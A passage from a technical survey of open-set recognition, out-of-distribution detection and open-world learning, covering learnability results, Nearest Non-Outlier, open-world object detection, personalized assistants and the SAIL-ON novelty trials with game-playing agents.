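To see how much information the features contained, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both known and unknown images, an advantage no real detector has. With four networks trained on ImageNet, the classifier still could not fully separate known images from a hard set of unknown ones. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible for any method that uses those features. This is somewhat too strong, since a nonlinear classifier might separate more of the images, but a detector that has never seen the unknowns is unlikely to do nearly as well.

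Irrelevant features can also obscure useful ones. Keeping only the feature combinations that worked best for a given set of unknowns raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. The best combinations for one set of unknowns made detection worse on others, so a designer could not have chosen them in advance.

The experiments on uncertainty used ImageNet photos that show several known objects. A photo of a desk might reasonably be labelled "keyboard" or "monitor", and networks are uncertain about such images though they are ordinary. When Li and colleagues compared these photos with unknown images, AUROC was only about 0.6. Across 14 networks, detectors based on class scores accepted more than 60% of unknown images on average at the threshold that accepted 95% of known ones.

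A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another accepted more than 95% of examples from a second data set and more than 92% from a third. The second data set uses the same three labels as the training data, so accepting its examples was correct for open-set recognition, which aims to detect new classes. Accepting them was a failure only at the separate task of detecting a change of source.

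Li and colleagues also tested several remedies. They trained one network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of an "unknown" class. It rejected bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than cups. Larger networks with more training data did better. But even a very large one, pretrained on images from across the internet, left an error of more than 5% on the hard ImageNet test because the linear classifier could not tell some features apart.

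Modelling how common each input is among the training data does not solve the problem either. By Bayes' rule, whether an input x is probably unknown depends on the ratio p(x | unknown) ÷ p(x | known), and the training data provide only the denominator. In one example, known inputs follow a normal curve centred on 0 and unknown inputs follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The best detector rejects only high values. A perfect model of the known inputs gives low probability to values far from 0 on both sides, so a detector based on it would also reject −3, although that value is about 3,000 times as probable among known inputs as among unknown ones.

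But a designer who does not know which side the unknowns lie on has good reason to reject both extremes. The best detector in this example depends on information that no training procedure has, so its better performance is weak evidence that the ordinary detector was badly designed. The ordinary detector should be judged against what a detector can achieve without that information.

### What can be learned without examples of unknowns

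*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) analyzes mathematically when out-of-distribution detection can be learned, and *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends the results. Both papers call detection learnable if some algorithm, given enough known examples, gets close to the lowest error that its family of classifiers allows. It must do this for every combination of known and unknown distributions under consideration, at a rate that does not depend on the combination.

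If every combination is allowed, no algorithm succeeds with any family of classifiers that offers a real choice between accepting and rejecting. The proof depends on cases where known and unknown inputs overlap. Suppose known inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 2 and unknown inputs from 1 to 3. If unknowns almost never occur, the best classifier accepts everything up to 2. If nearly all inputs are unknown, the best one rejects everything above 1. The training data contain only known inputs, so they are the same in both cases, and the algorithm cannot tell which classifier to choose. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) points out that detection can be learnable despite overlap if the share of unknowns is known in advance.

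Fang and colleagues proved that even when overlap is forbidden, detection is still not learnable if the family of classifiers has a finite VC dimension and there is no limit on how many different inputs its members can accept. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way, and ordinary neural networks generally have a finite one. The result is surprising because a finite VC dimension normally guarantees that ordinary classification is learnable. They proved similar results for AUROC, so evaluating only the ranking does not avoid the problem.

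They also found restrictions that make detection learnable:

- There are finitely many possible inputs, known and unknown inputs do not overlap, and the family includes almost every possible classifier. Digital images of a fixed size meet the first condition, but there are so many possible images that the guarantee has little practical value.
- There are finitely many possible known distributions, and for each one a single classifier comes close to the lowest error on the known inputs and on every unknown distribution that might accompany them. Fang and colleagues call this compatibility. When the possible inputs are bounded, it is both necessary and sufficient.

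The compatibility condition limits which unknowns may occur, so a designer cannot verify it from the training data. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

Garov and Chaudhuri also considered a weaker standard, under which the algorithm must eventually succeed but the number of examples it needs may vary from case to case. This led to more positive results. The table shows what they proved when known and unknown inputs do not overlap. The last column also assumes that the region occupied by known inputs has a limited width.

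| Further assumption | Learnable if the number of examples may vary by case | Learnable with a fixed number of examples if the known region has limited width |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| A gap wider than some fixed distance separates known from unknown inputs | Yes | Yes |
| The known or the unknown inputs have a smooth density | Yes | Yes |
| The known inputs fill a convex region and have a density | Yes | No |

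The first row disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. If dogs in the training data lie at 0, 0.5 and 1, an input at 0.25 could be another dog or an unknown animal. Gaps will remain however many dogs the designer adds.

If there is a guaranteed gap between known and unknown inputs, a classifier can accept every input that is too close to a training example to be unknown and reject the rest. In the earlier one-dimensional example, if the gap is wider than 0.5, it accepts everything from −0.5 to 1.5, the region that had zero open-space risk with r = 0.5. This classifier never accepts an unknown, and it rejects fewer dogs as the training data fill in. But the number of examples it needs can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, and the designer has to know the width of the gap.

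This result is the best reply to Li and colleagues, although Garov and Chaudhuri's paper came first and does not discuss theirs. If a gap separates known from unknown inputs, distance from known examples is enough for a correct decision, even though it is not the probability of being unknown. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do well on benchmarks because real data have helpful properties like this. The disagreement is then about whether the gap survives in the features a network learns. It did not survive in Li and colleagues' experiment with cats and dogs, which people can easily tell apart. The reply is therefore convincing for unknowns that look very different from the known classes but weak for closely related ones.

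### Large-scale comparisons and results in 2026

*Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* combined three ways of training a network with five ways of scoring its outputs and compared them on the ImageNet tests P1, P2 and P3. Training with the entropic open-set loss improved almost all the scoring methods, and OpenMax was among those that benefited most. Most combinations were good at rejecting the known unknowns they had trained on, but they tended to do poorly on unknown classes absent from training, especially in the harder tests.

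In Van den Bergh and colleagues' 2026 comparison on the same three tests, the best AUROC was nearly perfect on P1 but just under 0.9 on the two harder tests.

Balachandran's corrected document tests, also from 2026, withheld one class at a time. The last column gives the AUROC of a linear classifier that was given labelled examples of the withheld class.

| Withheld class | Audited detector | Mahalanobis distance | Nearest neighbours | Classifier with labelled examples |
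|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memos | 0.911 | 0.937 | 0.924 | 0.985 |
| Résumés | 0.888 | 0.880 | 0.883 | 0.992 |
| Forms | 0.891 | 0.914 | 0.902 | 0.967 |
| Scientific papers | 0.818 | 0.862 | 0.849 | 0.959 |

The network's responses contained the information needed to recognize these documents, but detectors without labelled examples could use only part of it. Balachandran found a similar difference across 19 tests on seven data sets, which supports Li and colleagues' account. The detectors came closest to failing completely on messages from an online discussion group about Macintosh hardware, where they scored between 0.51 and 0.60, compared with 0.882 for the classifier with labelled examples.

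## Adding new classes after deployment

In the document tests just described, a classifier given labelled examples of a withheld class recognized that class better than any detector without them. Open-world learning obtains such examples from the inputs that a deployed system rejects.

### The definition of open-world recognition

Bendale and Boult define a solution to open-world recognition as five parts, [F, φ, ν, L, I]. Each known class has a positive integer as its label, and the label 0 means "unknown". The set K(t) contains the i classes known at time t.

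- φ(x) is a list of recognition functions, f₁(x) to fᵢ(x), one for each known class. Each gives a score for how well the input x fits its class, and each must limit open-space risk.
- ν is a novelty detector. It turns the list of scores into a number from 0 to 1, and 0 means that x belongs to no known class.
- F gives the system's answer. F(x) = 0 if ν(φ(x)) = 0, and otherwise F(x) is the class with the highest score.
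- L is a labelling process for the rejected inputs. If it finds m new classes, the known classes become K(t + 1) = K(t) ∪ {i + 1, …, i + m}.
- I is an incremental learner. It uses the newly labelled data to extend the list from i functions to i + m, and the m new functions must limit open-space risk too.

Without that last requirement, carelessly adding even one class could undo the system's ability to reject unknown inputs. If a new raccoon class had a flat boundary, for example, the system would label as raccoons distant inputs that it used to reject.

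### Nearest Non-Outlier

Nearest Non-Outlier, Bendale and Boult's own algorithm, represents each class by the mean of its training examples. The score for class i is

fᵢ(x) = Z × (1 − ‖Wᵀx − Wᵀμᵢ‖ ÷ τ)

where μᵢ is the class mean, W is a learned linear transformation that makes distances more useful for telling classes apart, and τ is the acceptance radius. Z is a positive constant that is the same for every class, so it never affects the answer. The score is positive only within τ of the mean, which is how the method limits open-space risk, subject to the earlier reservations about projected features. An input outside every radius is unknown, and any other input gets the label of the nearest mean.

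To add a class, a person labels a batch of rejected inputs, and the algorithm computes their mean and adds it to the list of class means. W, τ and the existing means do not change.

Suppose there are two features, W leaves distances unchanged and τ is 3. The mean for dogs is at (0, 0) and the mean for birds is at (10, 0). The system rejects three inputs, at (4, 2), (5, 3) and (3, 4), because each is farther than τ from both means. A person labels them "raccoon", and the system adds a third class with their mean, (4, 3).

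| Later input | Distance to dog, bird and raccoon means | Answer without the new class | Answer with the new class |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −1) | 1.0, 10.0, 5.7 | Dog | Dog |
| (5, 4) | 6.4, 6.4, 1.4 | Unknown | Raccoon |
| (2, 2) | 2.8, 8.2, 2.2 | Dog | Raccoon |
| (5, 8) | 9.4, 9.4, 5.1 | Unknown | Unknown |

The input at (2, 2) lies within the radius of both the dog and raccoon classes but is closer to the raccoon mean, so its label changes from dog to raccoon. This corrects an error if the animal is a raccoon and creates one if it is a dog.

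### The ImageNet experiment

Bendale and Boult tested the method on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet 2010, using hand-designed image features of a kind that deep networks have since replaced. In one experiment they learned W and τ on 50 classes, then added more until there were 200. In the other they started with 200 classes and increased the number to 500. They tested each stage with images from 100, 200 or 500 classes that the system had never learned. Learning W took 15 hours for 50 classes and 22 hours for 200, but adding a class afterwards only required computing an average.

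They defined the error as the sum of two rates:

error = (1/N) Σ [F(x) ≠ correct class] + (1/N′) Σ [F(x) ≠ unknown]

The first sum covers the N test images from known classes, and the second covers the N′ images from unknown ones. Each bracket equals 1 if its statement is true and 0 otherwise, so the total can reach 2. A system that rejects everything scores 1. A closed-set classifier that classifies 20% of known images correctly scores 1.8, because it can never output "unknown".

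The baseline was such a classifier, with the same class means but no radius. At the largest scale, with 500 known and 500 unknown classes, Bendale and Boult report an improvement of almost 74% over this baseline, which is almost certainly a relative gain in accuracy. *Online Open World Recognition* (De Rosa, Mensink and Caputo, 2016) reproduces figures showing that a nearest-mean classifier named about 19% of images correctly with 500 known classes on the same data and features. If half the test images are from unknown classes, its overall accuracy falls to about 10%, and a 74% relative gain would raise that to about 17%. Putting a threshold on the baseline's softmax output hardly helped.

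*A Review of Open-World Learning and Steps Toward Open-World Learning Without Labels*, from Boult's own laboratory, calls the experiment's evaluation "fundamentally flawed" because the system received labels for all the new data, whether or not it had rejected them. In use, people would label only what the system rejects, so the new class would be missing the raccoons that most resemble dogs. If a fourth raccoon in the example had appeared at (2, 2) before the new class existed, the system would have called it a dog and nobody would have labelled it. The raccoon mean would then stay at (4, 3), although the mean of all four raccoons is (3.5, 2.75).

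### What the scheme leaves to people

Someone has to decide when a group of rejected inputs forms a new class. A single rejected input could be an isolated oddity or the first member of a new class, and Geng and colleagues note that a method that evaluates inputs one at a time cannot distinguish the two. They also treat choosing which inputs to label as a separate task.

Someone must also decide how finely to divide the rejected inputs into classes, and with a fixed radius this choice affects whether a new class works. Suppose the system also rejects as many foxes as raccoons, with the foxes centred on (4, −4), and a person labels both groups "wild animal". The mean of the combined class is (4, −0.5), which is 3.5 units from the centre of either group. With a radius of 3, the new class rejects a typical fox and a typical raccoon, but it accepts an animal at (2.5, 0) that the system previously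 classified as a dog. Two separate classes would avoid this but might be finer than the user needs. Anyone adding a type of action to a permission catalogue faces a similar choice.

The labels usually come from a person. Mancini, Karaoguz and colleagues (2019), in *Knowledge is Never Enough*, moved part of this labeling to the web. When their robot rejects an object as unknown, it sends a picture of it to an image search engine, which returns a keyword. A person checks the keyword and corrects it if necessary, and the robot downloads training images for that word. In a demonstration, a two-armed robot identified a red hammer as unknown and learned it this way.

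On CIFAR-100, their system trained on web images was on average 3.5 percentage points more accurate than Nearest Non-Outlier trained on the data set's own images. When both systems trained on the data set's images, the lead was about 9 points, so web images were a usable but inferior substitute. The lead was smaller on objects filmed from a first-person viewpoint, which look quite different from web images.

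### Discovering categories automatically

A system can also form new classes without any labels. The one described in the 2020 review works as follows:

1. Store each rejected image's features until there are more than 250.
2. Group them with a clustering algorithm that links nearest neighbours and does not need to know the number of groups.
3. Discard groups whose members are too spread out, since these often mix several classes.
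4. Turn each remaining group of more than 20 images into a new class, and keep the other images for the next round.

Higher minimums give better-defined classes but slow down learning. If step 2 puts two classes in one group, the system cannot separate them later. If it splits a class, each part covers only some of the class's variety.

The researchers tested the system on a stream of 5,000 images, half from ImageNet's 1,000 known classes and half from 5 to 50 unknown classes. Their score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the system names known images correctly and groups unknown images well. The table gives the median score on the last 1,000 images.

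| Unknown classes | No new classes added | Automatic, without step 3 | Automatic, with step 3 | New classes labelled by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.477 | 0.553 | 0.573 | 0.722 |
| 10 | 0.387 | 0.506 | 0.556 | 0.643 |
| 25 | 0.337 | 0.424 | 0.496 | 0.580 |
| 50 | 0.330 | 0.404 | 0.453 | 0.525 |

Automatic discovery achieved about two thirds of the improvement that human labels gave, except with five unknown classes, where it achieved about 40%.

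Some of the shortfall may come from the system dividing the images differently from the data set, rather than from mistakes. The system formed one class of tree trunks and another of treetops, whereas the data set labels trees by species. Trunks and treetops do look different, and that division might be more useful than species for a robot that has to avoid obstacles. The right division depends on what the classes are for, so it cannot be determined from the images alone.

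### Open-world object detection

*Towards Open World Object Detection* (Joseph, Khan and colleagues, 2021) extended the open-world problem to object detection, in which a model draws a box around each object in an image and names it. The detector must mark objects of unknown classes as "unknown". A person then chooses which of these classes to add and supplies examples, and the detector learns them without retraining from scratch.

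Detectors have a difficulty that image classifiers lack. Their training photos contain many objects that nobody labelled, and ordinary training teaches the detector to treat these as background. The method of Joseph and colleagues, called ORE, adds three things to a standard detector:

- During training, it picks out background regions that look like objects but match no labelled one, and treats them as examples of "unknown".
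- It pulls the features of each class toward a class prototype and pushes them away from the other prototypes.
- It computes an energy, −log Σ e^(sᵢ), from the class scores sᵢ, and treats objects with high energy as unknown.

The dog and the raccoon in the first section had identical softmax outputs, but their energies are −6.0 and −2.0.

Joseph and colleagues divided 80 classes of everyday objects into four groups of 20 and introduced one group at a time. After the first group, an ordinary detector gave a known label to 13,396 unknown objects, compared with 8,234 for ORE. Even a reference detector trained with labels for all 80 classes did so 7,080 times. ORE still mislabelled some lookalikes, such as labelling a giraffe "horse".

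Later researchers found serious faults in this evaluation. To distinguish high energies from low ones, ORE fits curves to a validation set in which the unknown objects are labelled, although the task is supposed to provide no such labels. Zhao, Qiao and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Open World Object Detection*, call the resulting gains misleading. *Expanding Low-Density Latent Regions for Open-Set Object Detection* (2022) adds that ORE was then trained further on that set. Without this training, its detection score on known classes was 53.96 instead of 58.45, and it misclassified many known objects as unknown.

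The test images also had problems. Some came from a collection with labels for only 20 classes, so correctly detecting an unlabeled traffic light counted as a false alarm. Others were near-duplicates. Zhao and colleagues built a replacement test without these images and proposed two measures. The first is the share of unknown objects that the detector locates, and the second is the share of those located objects that it calls "unknown". If the detector locates 40 of 100 unknown objects and calls 30 of those 40 "unknown" and the other 10 "horse", the measures are 40% and 75%.

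Neither measure counts false alarms on empty background. Unknown recall, the share of unknown objects that a detector marks as unknown, does not count them either, so a detector could raise its recall by drawing "unknown" boxes everywhere. *Open World Object Detection in the Era of Foundation Models* (2023) calls unknown recall "inherently flawed" for this reason.

Counting the false alarms requires agreement on what an object is. Ammar (2024), in *Open-set object detection*, asks whether trees and buildings are unknown objects or background, and how to treat parts of objects. *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) still lists the lack of consensus on how to label unknowns as an obstacle to fair comparison.

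The detection test also has the same main fault as the 2015 experiment, since it supplies the training data for each new group of classes regardless of what the detector found. *Addressing the Challenges of Open-World Object Detection* (2023) proposes a "Practical Mode" in which the previous version of the detector has to find the regions containing new objects. As in deployment, objects it misses do not become training examples.

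### Forgotten classes, wrong labels and outdated thresholds

A neural network trained only on new classes tends to lose its ability to recognize the old ones. The table shows what happened when Joseph and colleagues added a second group of 20 classes to their detectors. Scores are mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how well a detector locates and names objects.

| Detector | First 20 classes, before the addition | First 20 classes, after it | New 20 classes |
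|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 56.2 | 4.1 | 25.7 |
| Ordinary, retrained on stored examples | 56.2 | 51.1 | 23.8 |
| ORE, retrained on stored examples | 56.3 | 52.4 | 25.6 |

Storing a few examples of each old class preserves most of ORE's accuracy on those classes. Its score on them was 8.7 with no stored examples, 46.8 with at least ten per class and 52.4 with at least 50. With 400 per class, the score rose only to 53.2, while the number of unknown objects given a known label rose from 7,772 to 11,461.

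Mancini and colleagues also replay stored images and penalize changes to the features the network has already learned. Accuracy fell considerably without the penalty, but too heavy a penalty kept the network from learning the new classes well. Nearest Non-Outlier avoids this kind of forgetting because it never changes W or the means of old classes, although it can still assign inputs to a nearby new class that it previously assigned to an old one.

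Wrong labels are harder to repair because they change which inputs people review afterwards. Suppose the person in the two-dimensional example had labelled the three raccoons "cat". The system would then accept every raccoon within 3 units of (4, 3) as a cat. Before the mistake, it rejected most of these raccoons and sent them to a person. Now it sends none of them, so human review no longer reveals the mistake. Periodic checks of accepted inputs would find it, but the open-world definition does not include them.

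Settings chosen for the first classes can also become unsuitable as classes are added. De Rosa and colleagues compared nearest-mean classifiers that began with 20 ImageNet classes and grew to 1,000. A classifier that kept its original distance measure ended with 6% accuracy, and one that updated the measure with each new example reached 19%.

They also replaced the fixed threshold with a running average of the classifier's confidence in the correct class. This was not enough for their version of Nearest Non-Outlier. On a stream of images in which classes appeared and disappeared, its average confidence was almost the same for known and unknown images, so no threshold could have separated them. A version that covered each class with many small balls instead of one large one did separate them. In these tests the classifier received the true label after every prediction, which a deployed system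 would seldom do.

The right boundary for one class can depend on which other classes are known. Fei and Liu (2016), in *Breaking the Closed World Assumption in Text Classification*, enclose each class of documents in a ball around its centre and set the radius using documents from the other known classes. Their method rejects unknown documents but does not learn new classes. It had the best F-measure in 23 of 28 settings on newsgroup messages and product reviews. With 25 known and 25 unknown types of product, it scored 0.615, against 0.533 for a standard support vector machine with a probability threshold.

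The classifier did poorly when only two classes were known, especially if they had little in common. When it was trained on messages about motorcycles and atheism, its F-measure for motorcycles was 0.324. Replacing atheism with cars raised this to 0.606, because the more similar class forced a tighter boundary. A new class can therefore improve the boundaries of the old ones, but only if the system recomputes them. Nearest Non-Outlier uses a fixed radius and does not recompute them.

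### Assistants that add concepts during use

Personalized assistants have to recognize particular things, such as one user's dog or blue cup. Several recent assistants, including RAP and R2P from 2025, keep a description of each thing in an external memory, so adding a new one requires no retraining, but the user has to register it by hand. *TAMEing the Open-World Personalization* (Hong, Lang and colleagues, 2026) presents TAME-O, an assistant that registers new things by itself during conversation.

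When a user's message refers to something, TAME-O retrieves the most similar concepts from its memory, giving more weight to recent observations because a pet or a person may look different after a few months. A multimodal language model then compares these candidates with the message and the recent conversation to decide whether the thing matches one of them or is new. The assistant also merges stored concepts that seem to be duplicates at regular intervals.

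Hong and colleagues tested it on two sets of conversations about pets, objects and people. The second set is harder because it includes groups of three pets of the same breed. The table gives the percentage of turns in which the assistant, using Qwen3.5-9B, identified the concept correctly.

| Method | 30 concepts | 45 concepts, with lookalikes |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity threshold | 36.8 | 33.4 |
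| Similarity threshold, with more weight on recent observations | 51.1 | 46.3 |
| Language model decides, without the extra weight | 69.7 | 66.6 |
| Language model decides, with the extra weight | 72.2 | 71.5 |

Most of the improvement came from using the language model to make the decision instead of applying a threshold to the similarity score. The full system still got more than a quarter of the turns wrong.

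The assistant's mistakes affect later conversations. If it mistakes a new dog for a familiar one, it stores the new dog's details under the familiar dog's name. If it mistakes a familiar dog for a new one, it creates a second entry and splits the dog's details between the two, an error Hong and colleagues call concept fission. The accuracy figures do not fully reflect this second error, because a match with any of the dog's entries counts as correct.

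The fission rate is the number of surplus entries divided by the number of turns about things that had already come up. By the end of the harder test, it was 22.0% without periodic merging and 13.8% with it. With 450 turns and 45 concepts, 13.8% is about 56 surplus entries, more than one for every real pet, object or person. The process doesn't include asking the user whether an entry is correct.

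## Agents and assistants that meet something outside their known options

An image classifier can label an input "unknown" and leave it for a person to look at later, but an agent in the middle of a task still has to do something. Stopping is also an action, and a delivery robot that stops in the road because it detects an unfamiliar object may make things worse. An agent's actions also affect what it observes next, so it may miss a change that appears only after an action it never takes. But it can also investigate, for instance by pushing the object to see whether it moves.

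What is new may not be an object at all. Holder, Langley and colleagues (2025), in *Introduction to open-world AI*, list eight types of novelty and illustrate them with chess:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Objects | The board has more columns |
| Agents | The opponent uses a new opening strategy |
| Actions | The opponent takes more time over each move |
| Relations | Rooks and bishops swap starting positions |
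| Interactions | Capturing a piece also removes one of the agent's own |
| Environment | All pieces move forward one square every three turns |
| Goals | Winning requires capturing one piece of each type |
| Events | Captured pieces return after a delay |

A classifier that rejects unfamiliar pieces would miss most of these changes, because the pieces look the same and only the rules or the opponent's behaviour are different.

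### Novelty in the world, in observations and in the agent

*A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2020) separates three common meanings of "novel". In this framework, the agent never has direct access to the world's state, w. A perceptual operator P, which covers sensors and any processing outside the agent, turns w into an observation x = P(w). The agent's recognition function f then maps x and the agent's current internal state to a new internal state and an action. E records all world states the agent has been through, including any it has forgotten.

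A new state w′ can be novel in three ways:

- World novelty: the smallest dissimilarity D_w(w, w′) to any state w in E exceeds a threshold δ_w.
- Observation novelty: the same holds for a second measure, D_o, which compares the states only after they have passed through P, with its own threshold δ_o.
- Agent novelty: f maps x to one of the internal states that mean "this is new", or cannot map it to any state.

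The designer chooses the dissimilarity measures to suit the task, so there are as many theories of novelty as there are choices.

Novelty in the world, in the observation and to the agent do not always occur together. If a robot that knows only dogs, birds and frogs labels a passing raccoon "dog", the raccoon is new in the world and in the observation but not to the agent. Boult and colleagues call this ignored novelty, and it corresponds to a missed unknown in open-set recognition. A raccoon behind a wall is imperceptible novelty, which no detector inside the agent could pick up. A familiar dog that looks strange because of a transmission error is faux novelty.

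A separate quantity, regret, expresses whether the novelty matters:

R = ℓ(w, a) − ℓ(w, a*)

Here ℓ is the loss for the task, a is the action the agent took and a* is the best action available. Only an oracle that knows the true state of the world can compute the regret exactly, and only after the agent has acted. Boult and colleagues call a world novelty "managed" when it causes almost no regret.

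One example is CartPole, a simulated cart with a pole hinged to the top. At each step the agent pushes the cart left or right, trying to keep the pole within 12 degrees of vertical and the cart on its track. It observes the position and speed of the cart and the angle and angular speed of the pole, but not gravity, the length of the pole or the strength of its own push. It simulates both pushes and picks the one that should leave the pole closer to upright.

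Boult and colleagues changed the strength of the push without changing the agent's simulation. The further the true strength was from the assumed one, the worse the agent predicted what it would see next, so the change was a novelty in both the world and the observations. Yet the agent kept the pole up just as well, except when the push was too weak to counter gravity or so strong that one push tipped the pole over. Reasonable changes to gravity and to the length of the pole also made no difference, probably because the agent only has to choose the better of two pushes, and it can usually do that even when its simulation has the wrong force. A steady sideways force on the cart did hurt performance, because it changes which push is better.

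An agent that stopped whenever its predictions failed would therefore have given up a task it was doing perfectly well. But low regret means only that the novelty did not affect the loss the designer specified. If ℓ counts only fallen poles, a change that makes the cart dangerous to bystanders also has zero regret.

### How the SAIL-ON trials worked

Most experiments on agents and novelty come from SAIL-ON, a programme that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran from 2019 to 2023. Ten teams built agents and six built tests. The test environments included Monopoly, CartPole, the shooting game ViZDoom, a version of Minecraft called Polycraft and a research copy of Angry Birds called Science Birds. By the end, each agent had to handle all eight types of novelty in three of the environments and a military one.

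The programme kept the evaluators separate from the agents' designers, because designers cannot be surprised by tests they write themselves. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (2025) describes how, for Monopoly, the evaluators kept their novelty generator secret and occasionally released small sets of novelties they had already used. Secrecy only partly solves the problem. Boult and colleagues argue that any procedure for generating novelties defines its own closed world, consisting of whatever it can produce.

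A trial is a sequence of games or tasks. The first ones are ordinary, and then the evaluators introduce a novelty that remains until the end. The agent doesn't know in advance when this will happen, and has to signal when it believes something has changed. A trial counts as correctly detected if the agent raises no false alarm before the change and at least one alarm after it. This is a strict standard. An agent with a 2% chance of a false alarm on each ordinary task has only a 67% chance of completing 20 of them without one.

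Two further measures compare the agent with a baseline agent that makes no attempt to handle novelty:

reaction performance = agent's score after the change ÷ baseline's score before it

task improvement = agent's score after the change ÷ (agent's score after it + baseline's score after it)

Suppose the baseline wins 65% of games before the change and 30% after it, while the agent wins 52% after it. The agent's reaction performance is 0.80, which means it wins less often than the baseline did before the change. Its task improvement is 0.63, where 0.5 would mean that the two did equally well after the change. Neither formula includes the agent's score before the change, so an agent that was always much better than the baseline can score highly without adapting.

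### Monopoly

*Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments* (Thai, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes one of the most successful agents. The agent keeps an explicit model of the rules, predicts the state of the board after each move, and treats any mismatch as a sign of novelty. It then works out what must have changed. Suppose a Monopoly player with $500 pays the $50 fine to leave jail. The agent expects the player to have $450 left but observes $477. It considers every fine from $1 to $500 and keeps the only one that would leave $477, which is $23. It then updates its simulator with the new fine and plans its next moves by playing out short simulated games.

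This works well when the change affects something already adjustable in the model. Each part of the identification module checks for one type of novelty, so the designers had to foresee that a fine could change, but not what the new fine would be.

The outside evaluators tested the agent on more than 60 novelties, in at least 600 tournaments of 100 games each. New actions included staying in jail voluntarily for a fee, and new interactions included loans between players. The agent never raised a false alarm, and it detected the novelty in every trial except for hard relation novelties, where it missed 20%. Thai and colleagues report wins relative to a baseline of 65%. Converted back to win rates, before and after the change, the results are:

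| Novelty | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 92% → 99% | 84% → 88% | 89% → 93% |
| Interactions | 81% → 85% | 93% → 87% | 79% → 74% |
| Relations | 96% → 95% | 86% → 79% | 98% → 94% |

The misses show how an agent's behaviour limits what it can discover. One relation novelty required a player to build on all properties of a colour group at once, which matters only to a player who owns a whole group. If the rule applied to the expensive green group and the agent never completed that group, the agent could not notice it.

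The win rates never fell by more than about seven points, but the agent's ability to handle novelty explains only part of this. In the team's own tests, the agent won 82% to 90% of its games with its novelty component on and 68% to 76% with it off. It still won most games without the component, partly because some novelties hardly affected play.

Another SAIL-ON agent provides stronger evidence that detecting a change and coping with it are separate abilities. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) reports that the agent won 76% of its games when there was no novelty. In one hard category, its detection rate was only 32%, but it won 82% of its games. In another, its detection rate was 48%, twice that of its best competitor, but it won only 29% of its games while the competitor won 43%.

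### Angry Birds

In Angry Birds, the player launches birds from a slingshot to destroy pigs. In *NovPhy*, Gamage, Pinto and colleagues (2023) applied eight novelties, one of each type, to five physical situations in the game, such as rolling and falling. They designed every task so that solving it required dealing with the novelty. They tested 11 agents and 47 people who were not experienced players.

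The table gives the percentage of tasks passed late in the novel part of each trial. DQN is a standard reinforcement-learning agent trained on the ordinary tasks. The last column adds NAPPING, a component for adapting to new situations.

| Novelty | People | DQN | DQN with NAPPING |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pig or block in a new colour | 95 | 65 | 79 |
| New fan that blows objects sideways | 85 | 6 | 73 |
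| Stronger updraught | 78 | 7 | 56 |
| Magnetic wooden discs | 69 | 10 | 75 |
| Slingshot on the right instead of the left | 97 | 0 | 0 |
| Inverted gravity | 92 | 0 | 1 |
| Updraught that now pushes down | 78 | 7 | 45 |
| Storm after the first bird | 76 | 27 | 21 |

The comparison favours the agents. The researchers told the learning agents when the novelty began, and each agent had 40 novel tasks to adapt over, while people had four. Even so, the agents did better than people only on the magnetic discs.

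The agents scored zero because they relied on a ready-made tool to calculate the path of each shot, and the tool was built for normal gravity and a slingshot on the left. NAPPING could change which shot the agent chose but not how the tool aimed it. Every agent therefore failed when the slingshot was moved, although people found this the easiest change. Any part of a system that its designers treat as fixed can fail in this way.

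People were also much better at noticing novelty. They correctly detected it in 96% of trials, nearly always on the first novel task. Datalab, the best of the agents that had to detect novelty for themselves, did so in about 45% of trials and took around eight tasks. It monitored its pass rate for changes, so it could detect a novelty only after failing, or succeeding, more often than usual.

### Architectures that revise a model of the world

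Like the Monopoly agent, several other agents from this period make predictions, compare them with what they observe, revise their models and plan again. They differ mainly in how they revise their models. Holder and colleagues describe HYDRA, which looks for changes to its model that would make its predictions match its observations again. Its developers tested it on Polycraft, Science Birds and a three-dimensional CartPole. Coltrane, tested on Monopoly and ViZDoom, writes small changes to its model as probabilistic programs and prefers the smallest change that explains the evidence. A third system, built for a Polycraft-like world, combines a planner with reinforcement learning and computer vision.

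*NovelGym* (2024) lists two more methods. WorldCloner learns a symbolic description of the ordinary world and detects novelty by looking for departures from it. SPOTTER learns new operators, the planner's building blocks, when the existing ones can't produce a working plan. For simpler experiments, *NovGrid* (2022) provides a standard set of novelties that researchers can add to existing grid worlds, small games in which an agent moves between squares.

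Holder and colleagues draw two lessons from SAIL-ON that raise doubts about this approach. An agent's performance after a change did not directly depend on how accurately it detected the change, because some agents were robust to it. The teams also developed ways for agents to describe what had changed, but this did not significantly improve the agents' ability to adapt.

*Challenges, Evaluation and Opportunities for Open-World Learning* (Kejriwal, Kildebeck and colleagues, 2024) sets a higher goal than robustness. It distinguishes weak, semi-strong and strong forms of open-world learning and argues that a fully developed system should be "antifragile", meaning that it gets better at handling disruptions by experiencing them, as an immune system does. The Monopoly trials could not test for this because each tournament contained only one novelty.

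### Language-model agents and hidden changes

Language-model agents have no explicit rulebook to compare with the world. Their assumptions are implicit in the commands they choose, which makes it hard to know what change would count as novel. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, solve this by starting from a success. Their method has three steps:

1. Let GPT-5.5 complete a computer task several times, and have a model list what the successful attempts took for granted, such as a folder being writable.
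2. Change the computer so that one of those assumptions is false, leaving the instructions and the grading script as they were.
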